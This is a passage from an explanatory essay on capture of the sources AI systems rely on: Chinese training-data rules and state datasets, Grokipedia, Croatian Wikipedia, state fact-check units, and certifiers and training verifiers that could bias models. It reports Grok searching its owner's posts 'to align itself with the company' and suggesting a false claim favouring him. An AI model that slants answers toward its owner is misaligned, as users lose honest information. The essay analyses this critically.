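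Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, suggests that the authorities tolerate some illegal material because models learn better from varied sources. A developer can pass the manual check with 160 bad items out of 4,000, or 4%, though the software check allows only 2%. A dataset that meets the standard could therefore teach a model a good deal about forbidden subjects. The newsletter mentions that DeepSeek's model will discuss Tiananmen Square when people run it on their own computers.

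Chinese developers can also get around the limits on sources through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on answers collected from a powerful one. According to Pierson and Wang, they rely on it heavily. A Chinese model trained on a foreign model's answers could learn something from foreign newspapers that its developer would have had to reject as sources. The data standard requires developers to record which AI service produced such text and when, and to filter it like any other data. But the record would not show what the foreign model was trained on.

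It's hard to tell how these rules have affected models' answers. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Chinese government in the tests by Waight and colleagues, but it came out months before the standards took effect. Its developer also had to follow rules about what a chatbot may say, so even a newer model with the same slant would not show that the limits on sources had caused it. To find out, researchers would have to train one model on a filtered dataset and another on the unfiltered version, then give both the same training afterwards.

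### A dataset and a model from the internet regulator

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has also supplied text directly. One of its committees announced a dataset of 50 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Developers can download it from the regulator's website after registering and verifying their identity. The government has approved the contents as consistent with its policies.

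The dataset's 50 billion tokens are only 2.5% of the 2 trillion that Meta used for the initial training of Llama 2. The Decoder therefore says the dataset is probably too small to produce a capable large model by itself, but that developers could mix it with other data or use it to adjust the views a model expresses.

A small dataset can still have a large effect if it comes late in training, as the scripted articles did in the Llama 2 experiment. The same articles would probably have had much less effect if they had been scattered among trillions of tokens. Developers who worry about the 5% limit may also be drawn to the regulator's dataset, since a source that the government has already checked is unlikely to fail. The effect on models' answers would depend on how many developers use the dataset and at what stage of training, and there is no public measurement of either.

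The regulator has more control over a model from the China Cyberspace Research Institute, which reports to it. According to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, the institute built the model on Xi Jinping's philosophy and other material that follows the official line. The model also uses a curated knowledge base of data produced in China. It answers questions, writes reports and translates between Chinese and English. When the article appeared, only the institute had access to the model, so outsiders could not measure how it answered.

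The institute justifies this design by saying that "the professionalism and authority of the corpus" ensure the quality of what the model writes. That is fair for some questions, such as what Xi has said about data security, which his collected speeches should answer more reliably than the open web. But on whether the data security policy has worked, the knowledge base will mostly contain the government's opinion of itself. The institute chooses the texts and runs the model, so no independent document can reach the model unless the institute lets it in.

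The Decoder suggested that restrictions on training data might weaken Chinese models and set China back in its race with the United States. But Pierson and Wang describe Chinese models as performing nearly as well as more expensive American ones, so the restrictions seem to have done less harm than one might have expected. Perhaps the restrictions remove too little text to matter for most tasks, or distillation makes up for what they remove.

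### Data for foreign developers

China also offers training data to the rest of the world. Pierson and Wang report that government laboratories and state-owned media have curated large datasets that anyone can download. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory created the biggest, WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It covers history, law, current events, medicine, literature and sport, and is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

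Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Pierson and Wang that such datasets could appeal to developing countries where Chinese models are already popular, and tie those countries to Chinese technology. Brandon Stewart, who worked with Waight on the study of state media, worries that AI separates a message from its source. He says people might feel differently about an answer if they knew it came from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

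The planning documents are more modest than the newspaper report suggests. Pierson and Wang write that a blueprint from the National Data Administration calls on China to share its datasets worldwide. The agency's April 2026 draft, which CSET translated as *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), encourages dataset builders to take part in "the development of the global data ecosystem" and public-interest institutions to release basic datasets as public goods, but it doesn't promise foreigners anything specific. The government issued the final version in June, and its wording on this may be stronger.

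Pierson and Wang say China also promised to share data with dozens of developing countries at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan that several government departments released at the same event. The plan includes a larger supply of high-quality data, better access to computing power and support for open-source development.

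Most of the data in the draft blueprint comes from fields that have little to do with propaganda, such as manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, weather forecasting and self-driving cars. The government has no reason to falsify a dataset on how factory machines wear out, because its own factories would suffer. In such fields the agreement rate should be close to 1. But the draft also covers education, culture and public security, where the official position may matter more, and a foreign developer who checked only the industrial data would not learn how reliable the data in those fields is.

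The label "high-quality" can also mislead foreign developers, who could easily take it to mean only that the data is clean and accurate. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, examined the technical standards that define it. Their criteria include a dataset's size, security, results and range of uses, and whether its viewpoint is "correct". The standards also exclude content that violates "socialist core values".

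According to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), China had about 120,000 such datasets by the end of June 2026. The figure a year earlier was just over 35,000. Both counts come from the government, and they don't show how many of the datasets touch on politics or how many are open to foreigners.

The government is also building a national platform to list datasets and evaluate their quality. The draft blueprint aims for "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition", so that a dataset which passes in one place is accepted everywhere and developers don't have to repeat the same checks. A single judgement about a dataset's viewpoint could then also apply across the whole country. Hoffman is more worried about policing and the social credit system, which keeps records on the conduct of people and companies. She argues that the plan will help the state combine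 and trace data for both.

No one has yet measured WanJuan's effect on answers either, though its openness should make this easier. Researchers can search it for scripted articles, or compare two copies of a model, one trained on it and the other on similar text from elsewhere. But this advantage disappears if a company adds WanJuan to its training data without telling anybody.

### What happens when a model crosses the border

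Colville tried two foreign versions of DeepSeek's models in early 2025. A Californian company had retrained one on additional data, apparently to remove its political slant. Its answers about Taiwan were more balanced than the original's, but they still contained, as fact, the statement that Taiwan "has been Chinese territory since ancient times". They also included the claim that most countries recognise Beijing as the only legal representative of a China that includes Taiwan. Most countries do recognise Beijing as China's only legal government, but many, including the United States, have not endorsed its claim to Taiwan.

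The other was a trial version of DeepSeek-R1 that the chip company Nvidia ran on its own service. Nvidia advertised the service as a way to keep a company's data secure, but appeared not to have changed the model. The model produced answers defending China's human rights record in Xinjiang and describing unification with Taiwan as unstoppable. Nvidia declined to comment.

These were informal trials with a handful of questions, so they can't show how often the models answer like this. They also can't show whether the slant came from the training data or from later training on how to respond. Colville didn't know whether more retraining could remove the slant completely. The trials do show that a company can fully control where a model runs and still pass on a government's position to its customers.

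In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek's developers described some of their filtering as a way to reduce bias, writing that they removed "contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures". Colville points out that their only example concerned American culture, and suspects that they would treat human rights as one of these regional values. The paper doesn't say this, but the suspicion is reasonable because China's rules call for "objectivity" in training data and its government ultimately decides what is objective.

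### When an official page changes

A government doesn't need its own dataset if chatbots already treat its website as reliable. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer official sources, and this preference benefits elected governments as much as any others.

Suppose a health agency has said for years that a common painkiller does not cause heart disease. A new minister takes office, and the agency's web page now describes the question as open. Chatbots that search the web could repeat the new wording within days, with a correct citation. The agency has done its job if new studies led to the change, but if the studies are the same and only the minister is different, the page is captured on that question.

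To measure the effect on chatbots, researchers would need answers from before the change to compare with answers to the same questions afterwards. They would also need to ask about pages that hadn't changed, because companies often update their chatbots and the answers might have changed anyway. They would have to repeat the test with web search switched off, since a model may still give the old advice from its training data.

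In a country with a free press, universities and medical associations can publish their objections, and health agencies abroad keep their own pages. A chatbot can present the disagreement to users if it retrieves several of these sources, but it may never retrieve them if its operator always ranks the national agency first.

Claims about the influence of state-backed encyclopaedias on AI need the same kind of evidence. Even if a government has slanted every article, the encyclopaedia can't affect an AI system unless its text reaches the system through training or search. Researchers could establish that it has from training records, citations, or unusual phrases in a model's answers that match the encyclopaedia's text.

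## Can a company or a group of editors capture a reference work?

Companies and volunteers can capture a reference work without any of a government's powers. They can write their own, and critics accuse Elon Musk's company xAI of doing this with its encyclopaedia, Grokipedia. They can also take over an existing one, as a group of editors did with the Croatian edition of Wikipedia.

### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

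In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, which he describes in his blog post *Grok* (2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched Musk's posts on X for words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk, according to The Verge's *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*.

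Grok could search all of X and the web, but its search terms led mostly to one man. The choice of search terms, like a change in ranking, leaves no trace in the documents themselves.

xAI gave its own explanation in a statement that Willison reproduced on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and published the details.

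If that is right, nobody intended the behaviour, and Carpenter and Moss would probably not call it capture. Willison admitted that his question was an obvious trap. It has no factual answer, so the episode can't show that Grok had become less accurate. But if a few lines of instructions can stop a model from consulting its owner, they could also make it do so. Musk had already manipulated Grok's responses case by case, according to a New York Times analysis cited in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

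### An encyclopaedia written by Grok

Grokipedia began as a response to an accusation that activists had captured Wikipedia. In September 2025, the investor David Sacks complained on X that "an army of left-wing activists" maintained Wikipedia's biographies, and that AI developers now trusted Wikipedia as training data. Elon Musk replied by announcing Grokipedia, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025). He said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

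Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk said his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did.

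The two encyclopaedias also cite different sources:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that score 0.6 or more out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

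The comparisons in the first three rows are made against Wikipedia's own list of sources, which favours Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles are also longer and cite twice as many sources, so they are more likely to include a bad one. The last row is the fairest comparison, and it shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Musk could object that the experts behind the ratings in that row share Wikipedia's outlook. He would find it harder to defend Grokipedia's 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cites, though these are a tiny fraction of the total.

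Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia's paid data service, although he did this study independently. He and Mantzarlis also report, in Grokipedia's favour, that 19 of its 100 most-cited sites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

The average political difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia is smaller than some press coverage suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes earlier research in which both encyclopaedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Individual articles can differ much more. At launch, Grokipedia's article on gender began by defining it as a binary classification based on biological sex, while Wikipedia's began with the social, psychological and cultural aspects of gender.

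A shift to the right doesn't show which encyclopaedia is more accurate, since it could either correct a slant or create one. Counting mistakes is more informative. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him and none in Wikipedia's. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. But in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also thinks Grok is good at finding details that Wikipedia's editors have missed. The baseball mix-up doesn't help Musk in any obvious way, so it looks like an ordinary error.

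### Who can change Grokipedia?

At first, readers could not change anything. A few weeks after the launch, xAI let them highlight a passage and suggest an edit, but Grok decides whether to accept it and makes the change itself. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, reports that xAI has not published the guidelines for these decisions.

Appeals to Grok can work. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the reporter Charlie Savage describes how an experienced Wikipedia editor got Grok to correct a false entry by showing it Savage's blog post about the entry. Renée DiResta, who studies how information spreads online, waited about two weeks for Grok to fix errors about her own work. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she contrasts this with Wikipedia, where she can present evidence to human editors on a public discussion page and appeal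 if they disagree.

Grok also soon became the main source of suggestions, making more than three-quarters of them by early 2026, according to an analysis published in CJR by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it was at least not favouring itself.

On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to the entry on its owner, Musk, that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times. This is the sort of error a captured reference work would be expected to make, because the claim still favoured the owner after the facts had changed. But it was one suggestion, and Grok rejects many of its own. Researchers could learn more by comparing its errors about Musk with its errors about other people in the files.

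Editing on Grokipedia then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April. About 13,000 suggestions were still pending in August. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

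The missing facts included SpaceX's stock market listing in June. SpaceX is Musk's rocket company, and its AI unit now includes xAI's operations, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Musk had no obvious reason to hide the listing, so the freeze looks more like neglect than capture. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, but for five months readers could not get errors corrected.

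DiResta and Robertson also found that the public record of edits was unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the article still contained the change. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, this happened to nine of the ten edits from the launch week.

### Grokipedia in other companies' chatbots

People can encounter Grokipedia's claims through chatbots without visiting the site. The Guardian found that ChatGPT cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions, according to Tech Digest's *Musk's Grokipedia content begins appearing in ChatGPT replies*. One of those answers repeated a claim about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. Anthropic's Claude cited Grokipedia too. OpenAI replied it aims to use a broad range of publicly available sources.

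Larger counts suggest that AI systems still rarely cite Grokipedia. The Verge's *AI chatbots citing Grokipedia* reports that the analytics firm Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 of 9.5 million Gemini answers, 7,700 of 14 million Copilot answers, and only two of 14 million Perplexity answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a later Ahrefs count of roughly 356,000 citations across several AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

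The citations tend to appear in answers about obscure subjects, which is consistent with the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues described. Grokipedia has six million machine-written articles, so it can fill many of those voids.

Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers could narrow an assistant's sources in a different way, if the company gave its partners' articles priority. There is little evidence on whether this happens. CJR's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that such deals did not guarantee that a chatbot would cite the partner accurately, but this doesn't show that the deals kept other publishers out. To test for that, researchers would have to compare the sources a chatbot retrieved before and after a deal.

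### Ten years of control at Croatian Wikipedia

Volunteers started Croatian Wikipedia in 2003. Each language edition of Wikipedia largely governs itself, and some of its volunteers serve as administrators, who can delete pages, lock them against changes and block other users. These powers are meant for dealing with vandals, but if enough of a small edition's administrators are allies, they can also use these powers against people who disagree with them.

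A group of administrators and editors effectively controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. They seem to have been "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. They systematically wrote and edited articles that distorted history in line with the views of the Croatian far right. The Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) calls this "project capture".

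Volunteers elsewhere in the Wikimedia movement had worried about the edition's problems for more than a decade, according to Cyber Security News. They could complain formally through a public discussion on a site shared by all the editions, but this did not solve the problem. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, quotes the assessment on the "evident failure" of that process and the damage this failure could do to public confidence in self-governance.

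The group lost control in 2020. The foundation investigated, banned an administrator, and published its assessment in June 2021.

According to the assessment, the capture was partly due to the region's unusual set of editions. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian speakers can understand one another, yet each language has its own edition, and a fourth covers Serbo-Croatian as a whole. Editors who lost an argument in the Croatian edition could move to another one instead of staying to fight, which likely left the group with fewer opponents. Separate editions may therefore make capture easier, but they also let readers compare articles, which may make it easier to notice.

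### Does openness protect a reference work?

Supporters of open reference works usually argue that anyone who sees a mistake can correct it, and that many editors with different views will balance one another. Some evidence supports this. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, cites a 2019 study of American users of English Wikipedia, which found that the more edits an article had, the more politically balanced its contributors were on average. But this may not apply to an edition with few editors, particularly if some of them can block the rest.

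| | Croatian Wikipedia under the group | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit? | Any volunteer whom the administrators have not blocked | Grok, with suggestions from readers |
| Who hears appeals? | Local administrators, then the wider Wikimedia community and the foundation | Grok |
| Do past versions stay visible? | Yes, in a public history of each article | Only partly, in an unreliable log of suggestions and in outside archives |
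| Are there rivals? | Three editions in closely related languages | Wikipedia, from which it copied much of its text |

Croatian Wikipedia was formally far more open than Grokipedia, but one group controlled it for about ten years. Its public history let outsiders see what was happening, but they had no effective way to stop it. A central organisation with authority over the administrators finally resolved the problem. Decentralisation had helped the group by leaving decisions to a small local community.

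Openness did make the problem possible to prove, because investigators could see who had changed what, and when. At Grokipedia, outsiders had to piece together the edit history from web archives and a log whose entries had changed. Nobody outside the company can overrule its decisions, so a dissatisfied reader can only use another encyclopaedia.

Control would also take less effort at Grokipedia. The Croatian group had to hold its posts for years against complaints from other volunteers, whereas xAI could change every article with a new instruction to Grok. This would help the company correct a widespread mistake, and the Tow Center found that Grok initially decided on the typical suggestion in about three minutes. But readers have to trust the company to use this power well. So far, there is more evidence that xAI could capture Grokipedia for Musk than that it has done so.

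Two cases can't show how often open reference works are captured, especially since the Croatian one is well known because it went so badly. The Croatian case does show that activists can take over an edition of Wikipedia, so the accusation by Sacks and Musk against the English edition is not absurd. To prove it, they would have to show that editors reject well-sourced corrections that favour the right and accept similar ones that favour the left. A left-leaning slant alone would not be enough. EDMO says that the editors apply the same standards to newspapers on both sides. Wikipedia publishes its edits and most of the arguments about them, so Musk could check whether editors treat corrections from the two sides differently.

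## What happens when the fact-checking body is captured?

A fact-checking body gives readers a verdict, often a single word such as "false", whereas an encyclopaedia gives them an article whose sources they can weigh for themselves. Software can copy the verdict onto thousands of posts or chatbot answers, and readers who see only that label have much less evidence for judging whether it is wrong.

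### From a claim to a label

An automated fact-checker first picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim and ignores greetings, opinions and questions. It then compares each claim with an archive of earlier verdicts, much as a grounded chatbot compares a question with passages in its index. This lets it match claims that are worded differently. If a stored claim is close enough, the fact-checker copies its verdict. If nothing matches, it retrieves documents, and a model classifies them as supporting the claim, contradicting it or leaving it open.

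Suppose a resident of Varnholt, the invented town with the lead smelter, posts: "Morning all. More than a third of the homes tested near the smelter have too much lead in their water." The program drops the greeting and looks up the rest in one of two archives.

| | Independent archive | Ministry's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Closest stored claim | Over a third of tested homes exceed the lead limit | Homes near the smelter have unsafe levels of lead in their water |
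| Reason on file | A university found 21 of 60 homes above the limit | Water leaves all three treatment plants within the limit |
| Label on the post | True | False |

In both cases, the program works as its developer intended. When it checks posts against the ministry's archive, "false" means only that a post contradicts the official position, but readers see the same word an honest checker would use.

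The ministry gains more from storing a verdict than from supplying documents. If its archive had no matching entry and the program retrieved the ministry's press release instead, a careful model should conclude that the release neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The release covers water leaving the treatment plants, and water can pick up lead on its way to a tap. When the archive holds a verdict, the program uses it without that reasoning, so a better model offers no protection at this step.

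A controller can also get the labels it wants without storing any false facts. It can check only its critics, which fills the archive with their mistakes and none of its own. Or it can vary how literally it reads a claim. If the resident had written "a third of the homes near the smelter", a strict checker could call this false because the university tested only 60 homes, while a lenient one would accept it as a fair summary. A ministry that is strict with critics and lenient with itself can defend each verdict separately.

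### India's attempt to check claims about its government

In April 2023, India's government amended its rules for social media companies. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, companies had to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. A company that left such a post up risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection against liability for what its users post.

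The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press organisations challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about it in January 2024, so the case went to a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar. He sided with the challengers that September, and the court then struck the rule down two to one (Sahyaja MS, *Bombay High Court strikes down IT Rules amendments of 2023 as unconstitutional*).

Chandurkar's opinion in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024) gives several reasons that also bear on captured evidence:

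- The government would be an arbiter in its own cause. It was the party with a grievance about the information, and it would appoint the unit that decided whether the information was false.
- The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading" or tell the unit how to identify such information. Chandurkar was particularly concerned about "misleading", which can mean many things.
- The constitution's guarantee of free speech does not include a "right to the truth", and the state has no duty to ensure that citizens receive only information that its own unit has approved.
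- A newspaper could print a report that a platform would have to remove, although the words were the same.

Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* also cites the chilling effect on platforms. A company that could lose its legal protection over one post, under a rule it can't interpret, has good reason to remove lawful posts as well.

Justice Neela Gokhale, who voted to uphold the rule, accepted that the challengers' fears about the government's intentions were justified, but she saw no reason to presume that the unit's members would be biased just because the government had appointed them. She thought a platform might satisfy the rule by adding a disclaimer instead of removing a post. She also thought the courts would be the final arbiter, since platforms and users could take a dispute to them. Chandurkar replied that the chance to go to court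 was not an adequate safeguard.

The government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*). When the challengers asked who would decide what was fake, the government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire, which cites The Hindu. The government also said it did not intend to curb satire or criticism.

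The unit never used its powers, because the Supreme Court suspended the notification that set it up one day after the government issued it. There are therefore no verdicts to compare with the facts, and the case concerns only the unit's design. The High Court did not find that the unit would have lied. Many of its verdicts might have been useful, since a government usually knows better than a stranger on social media whether a pension scheme has closed. But the rule covered the subject on which the government has the most to hide.

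The rule would also have affected AI systems that never consulted the unit. If platforms had removed the posts it flagged, those posts would have been missing from later web crawls and search results.

### Russia's rival to independent fact-checkers

Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network publishes verdicts but cannot order anyone to remove content. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established association of fact-checkers, and Euronews (2025) thinks the resemblance is probably deliberate.

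The network's promoters announced it in November 2024 at a forum called "Dialogue on Fakes 2.0", according to EDMO. Its website opened on 8 April 2025, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry statement quoted by the Armenian site Fact Investigation Platform. The founders include the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, a non-profit that Moscow's city government set up. The European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation, the German broadcaster DW reports. ANO Dialog also ran an earlier site called War on Fakes.

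The ministry presented the network as a response to "fake stories and disinformation campaigns promoted by the West", according to TASS. A checker that decides in advance which side spreads falsehoods resembles Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who writes the conclusion first. But the founders' links to the state don't make every verdict wrong. The network also publishes instructions for checking photos, videos and quotations, according to another TASS report, and such techniques can work whoever teaches them. To find out how far the network is captured, researchers would have to compare its verdicts on claims that embarrass Russia with those on claims that embarrass other countries.

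The network is small. *GFCN Announces the Launch of Free Educational Projects for Fact-Checkers Worldwide*, an undated announcement from the Global Digital Forum, reports 22 investigations with more than 2.5 million views, a figure that comes from one of the network's founders. So few articles would be an almost negligible part of a training corpus of billions of pages. But a program that matches claims to stored verdicts needs only one entry to return a verdict, and on an obscure subject the network's entry may be the only one.

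A developer could exclude the network by accepting verdicts only from members of the established association. But this would make the association's membership list part of the evidence base, so anyone who gained control of admissions could influence every system that used the list.

### China's rumour platform and Singapore's corrections

China has run an official rumour-refuting platform, Piyao, since 2018. The internet regulator and the state news agency Xinhua oversee it, and it publishes refutations from government departments and state media. Many of these deal with health scares and frauds, where the government has good reason to be accurate. But when a rumour concerns the government's own conduct, the accused party or its superiors may supply the refutation, much as under the Indian rule.

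Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (2019), a minister can order a correction to a false statement of fact if the minister considers this to be in the public interest. The person who made the statement typically has to publish the government's correction, but can leave the original text up. Ministers can also order people to take a statement down.

Singapore's government points out that the law covers statements of fact and not opinions, and that the courts make the final decision. Someone who receives an order can ask the minister to cancel it and, if the minister refuses, appeal to the High Court. The court can set the order aside if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

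A correction does less damage to an AI system than a removal, because a model that retrieves the page can read both the claim and the correction. Singapore's court can also rule on the facts, which is a stronger check than an appeal inside the same ministry would be. But ministers choose which statements to correct, and they have little reason to correct a falsehood that flatters them.

It is unclear whether any AI system treats these bodies' verdicts as authoritative. India's unit never received its powers, so no system can have relied on verdicts under that rule. A chatbot that searches the web could retrieve pages from the Russian or Chinese site or a Singaporean correction, as it could any public page, but that would be a weaker form of reliance than automatically copying their labels. Evidence of automatic copying would have to come from a developer's documentation, or from a test in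 which a system's labels changed after one of these bodies changed its verdict.

### Who would certify a truthful AI?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed institutions that would judge what AI systems write, much as fact-checking bodies judge what people write. It proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

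Two kinds of body would enforce the standard. A certifier would test systems before release, and an adjudicator would rule on particular statements after a complaint. Evans and colleagues expected large benefits if these bodies worked, because people could rely on an AI's statements without checking them.

They also warn that political interests could capture both certifiers and adjudicators. A captured certifier could require developers to "brainwash" their systems before release, and a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims. In their example of how this might happen without a coup, a political group appoints sympathetic judges, who make a few slanted rulings on a controversial subject. Later judges follow those rulings as precedent, or evaluate new systems using AI systems approved under those rulings, so the slant persists after the original judges have left.

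To defend against capture, Evans and colleagues suggest that adjudicators base rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent, publish their reasoning where possible, and treat many judgements as provisional. They also suggest that AI systems be free to express almost any view with suitable caveats, including the view that the adjudicator is wrong. They regard it as a warning sign if an opinion is banned even when it is stated with caveats.

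This last defence lets outsiders test a certified system by asking it to present the best case against an official position, clearly labelled as a minority view, and seeing whether it refuses. However, one reader who discussed the paper online objected that people often disagree about whether a subject is controversial at all. A captured adjudicator could exploit this by declaring a question settled and insisting that only cranks dispute it.

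### Does it help to have several certifiers?

Evans and colleagues tentatively favoured several evaluation bodies over one, at least while the institutions were new, because a single group would find it harder to control what counts as true. They admitted that having more bodies also raises the risk that somebody captures at least one. To see how both can be true, suppose there are five bodies, each with the same independent chance of capture.

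| Chance that a given body is captured | At least one of five is captured | At least one of five is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 67% |

Which column matters depends on how people use the certificates. A developer that can choose its own certifier needs only one captured body to get a slanted model approved. If the public sees all five results, one honest body may be enough to warn people, provided they can tell which one is honest.

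A critic in the online discussion thought the second row was closer to reality, since almost every influential evaluation body already seemed captured to some degree. In that case, the reason to have several bodies is that at least one might escape capture. The chance of having an honest body is 20% with one body and 67% with five.

The weak point is the assumption that the certifiers are independent. A government that can appoint the head of one certifier can often appoint the heads of all five, and five private certifiers may depend on the same few developers for their fees. All five could then be captured together, and their agreement would still look like independent confirmation.

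The other option was decentralised evaluators. Evans and colleagues suggested Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as possible models. They thought such systems might be harder to capture because they rely on many people who live far apart and can be hard to identify. Croatian Wikipedia is a counterexample, since one group controlled it for about ten years, though it is only one small edition of the encyclopaedia.

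### The objection about "Ministries of Truth"

The most worrying criticism is that certification could do harm by winning people's trust. One commenter expected ordinary commercial chatbots to produce so much nonsense that people would learn to distrust them. Prestigious "Ministries of Truth" might prevent that by training and certifying systems that were truthful on most subjects but followed the party line on the rest.

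Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 95 are true and five, all on politically sensitive questions, are false. Without a certificate, its users believe 60% of the answers, so they accept 57 true ones and three false ones. With a certificate, they believe 95%, so they accept about 90 true ones and nearly five false ones. Most people would welcome that trade if the false answers were about film stars, but they should be much less willing to accept it if those answers determine how they vote.

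The students tested by Jones and colleagues did not clearly learn to distrust a bad chatbot unless somebody told them the right answers, but the objection assumes that people would otherwise learn to do so. If people trust chatbots anyway, an honest certifier is more useful than the critic allowed. The same finding makes a captured certifier more dangerous, because its users would be unlikely to notice.

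Another critic doubted that certifiers could measure truthfulness, because they can measure only whether evaluators find a statement acceptable. The critic preferred the word "credible" for a system that passes. Developers would then build systems that avoid statements an evaluator would reject, and those systems could still mislead people through stories, emphasis or careful omissions. The captured answer about Varnholt's water, in which every sentence was true, would probably pass.

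Defenders of the proposal replied that capture is a matter of degree. They argued that most questions people ask an AI are about things like science, software or whether to rent a particular flat, and that a political group would have to be extremely biased to distort the answers. They added that standards could be voluntary, with users choosing among competing evaluators. A critic answered that people would then choose evaluators who shared their ideology, and each camp would have its own version of the truth certified.

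One commenter usefully distinguished questions by how soon mistakes become apparent. A programmer learns quickly whether code runs, and a prediction market pays out when the event happens, so an evaluator that gets these wrong soon loses credibility. No comparable event settles why one social group earns less than another, so evaluators can keep giving a convenient answer for decades. Having many evaluators, or spreading the work among thousands of volunteers, offers much less protection on such questions.

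## What does a captured verifier teach a model?

A verifier scores answers while a model is still learning, whereas a fact-checking body judges posts and answers that already exist. The model can therefore learn the verifier's mistakes, which can then affect every later conversation.

### How a score changes a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on a question about Varnholt's tap water, and the verifier accepts only the ministry's position. The model writes eight answers. Six mention the homes with too much lead and score 0, while two call the water safe and score 1. Training software compares each score with the average, 0.25, and adjusts the model so that answers calling the water safe become more likely and answers mentioning the lead become less likely. This pushes the model toward the ministry's position even if it has never read a ministry document.

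Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version, to protect its other skills. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give the usual goal, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved, and β (beta) sets the price of moving. A standard result gives the best possible model for this goal:

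new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

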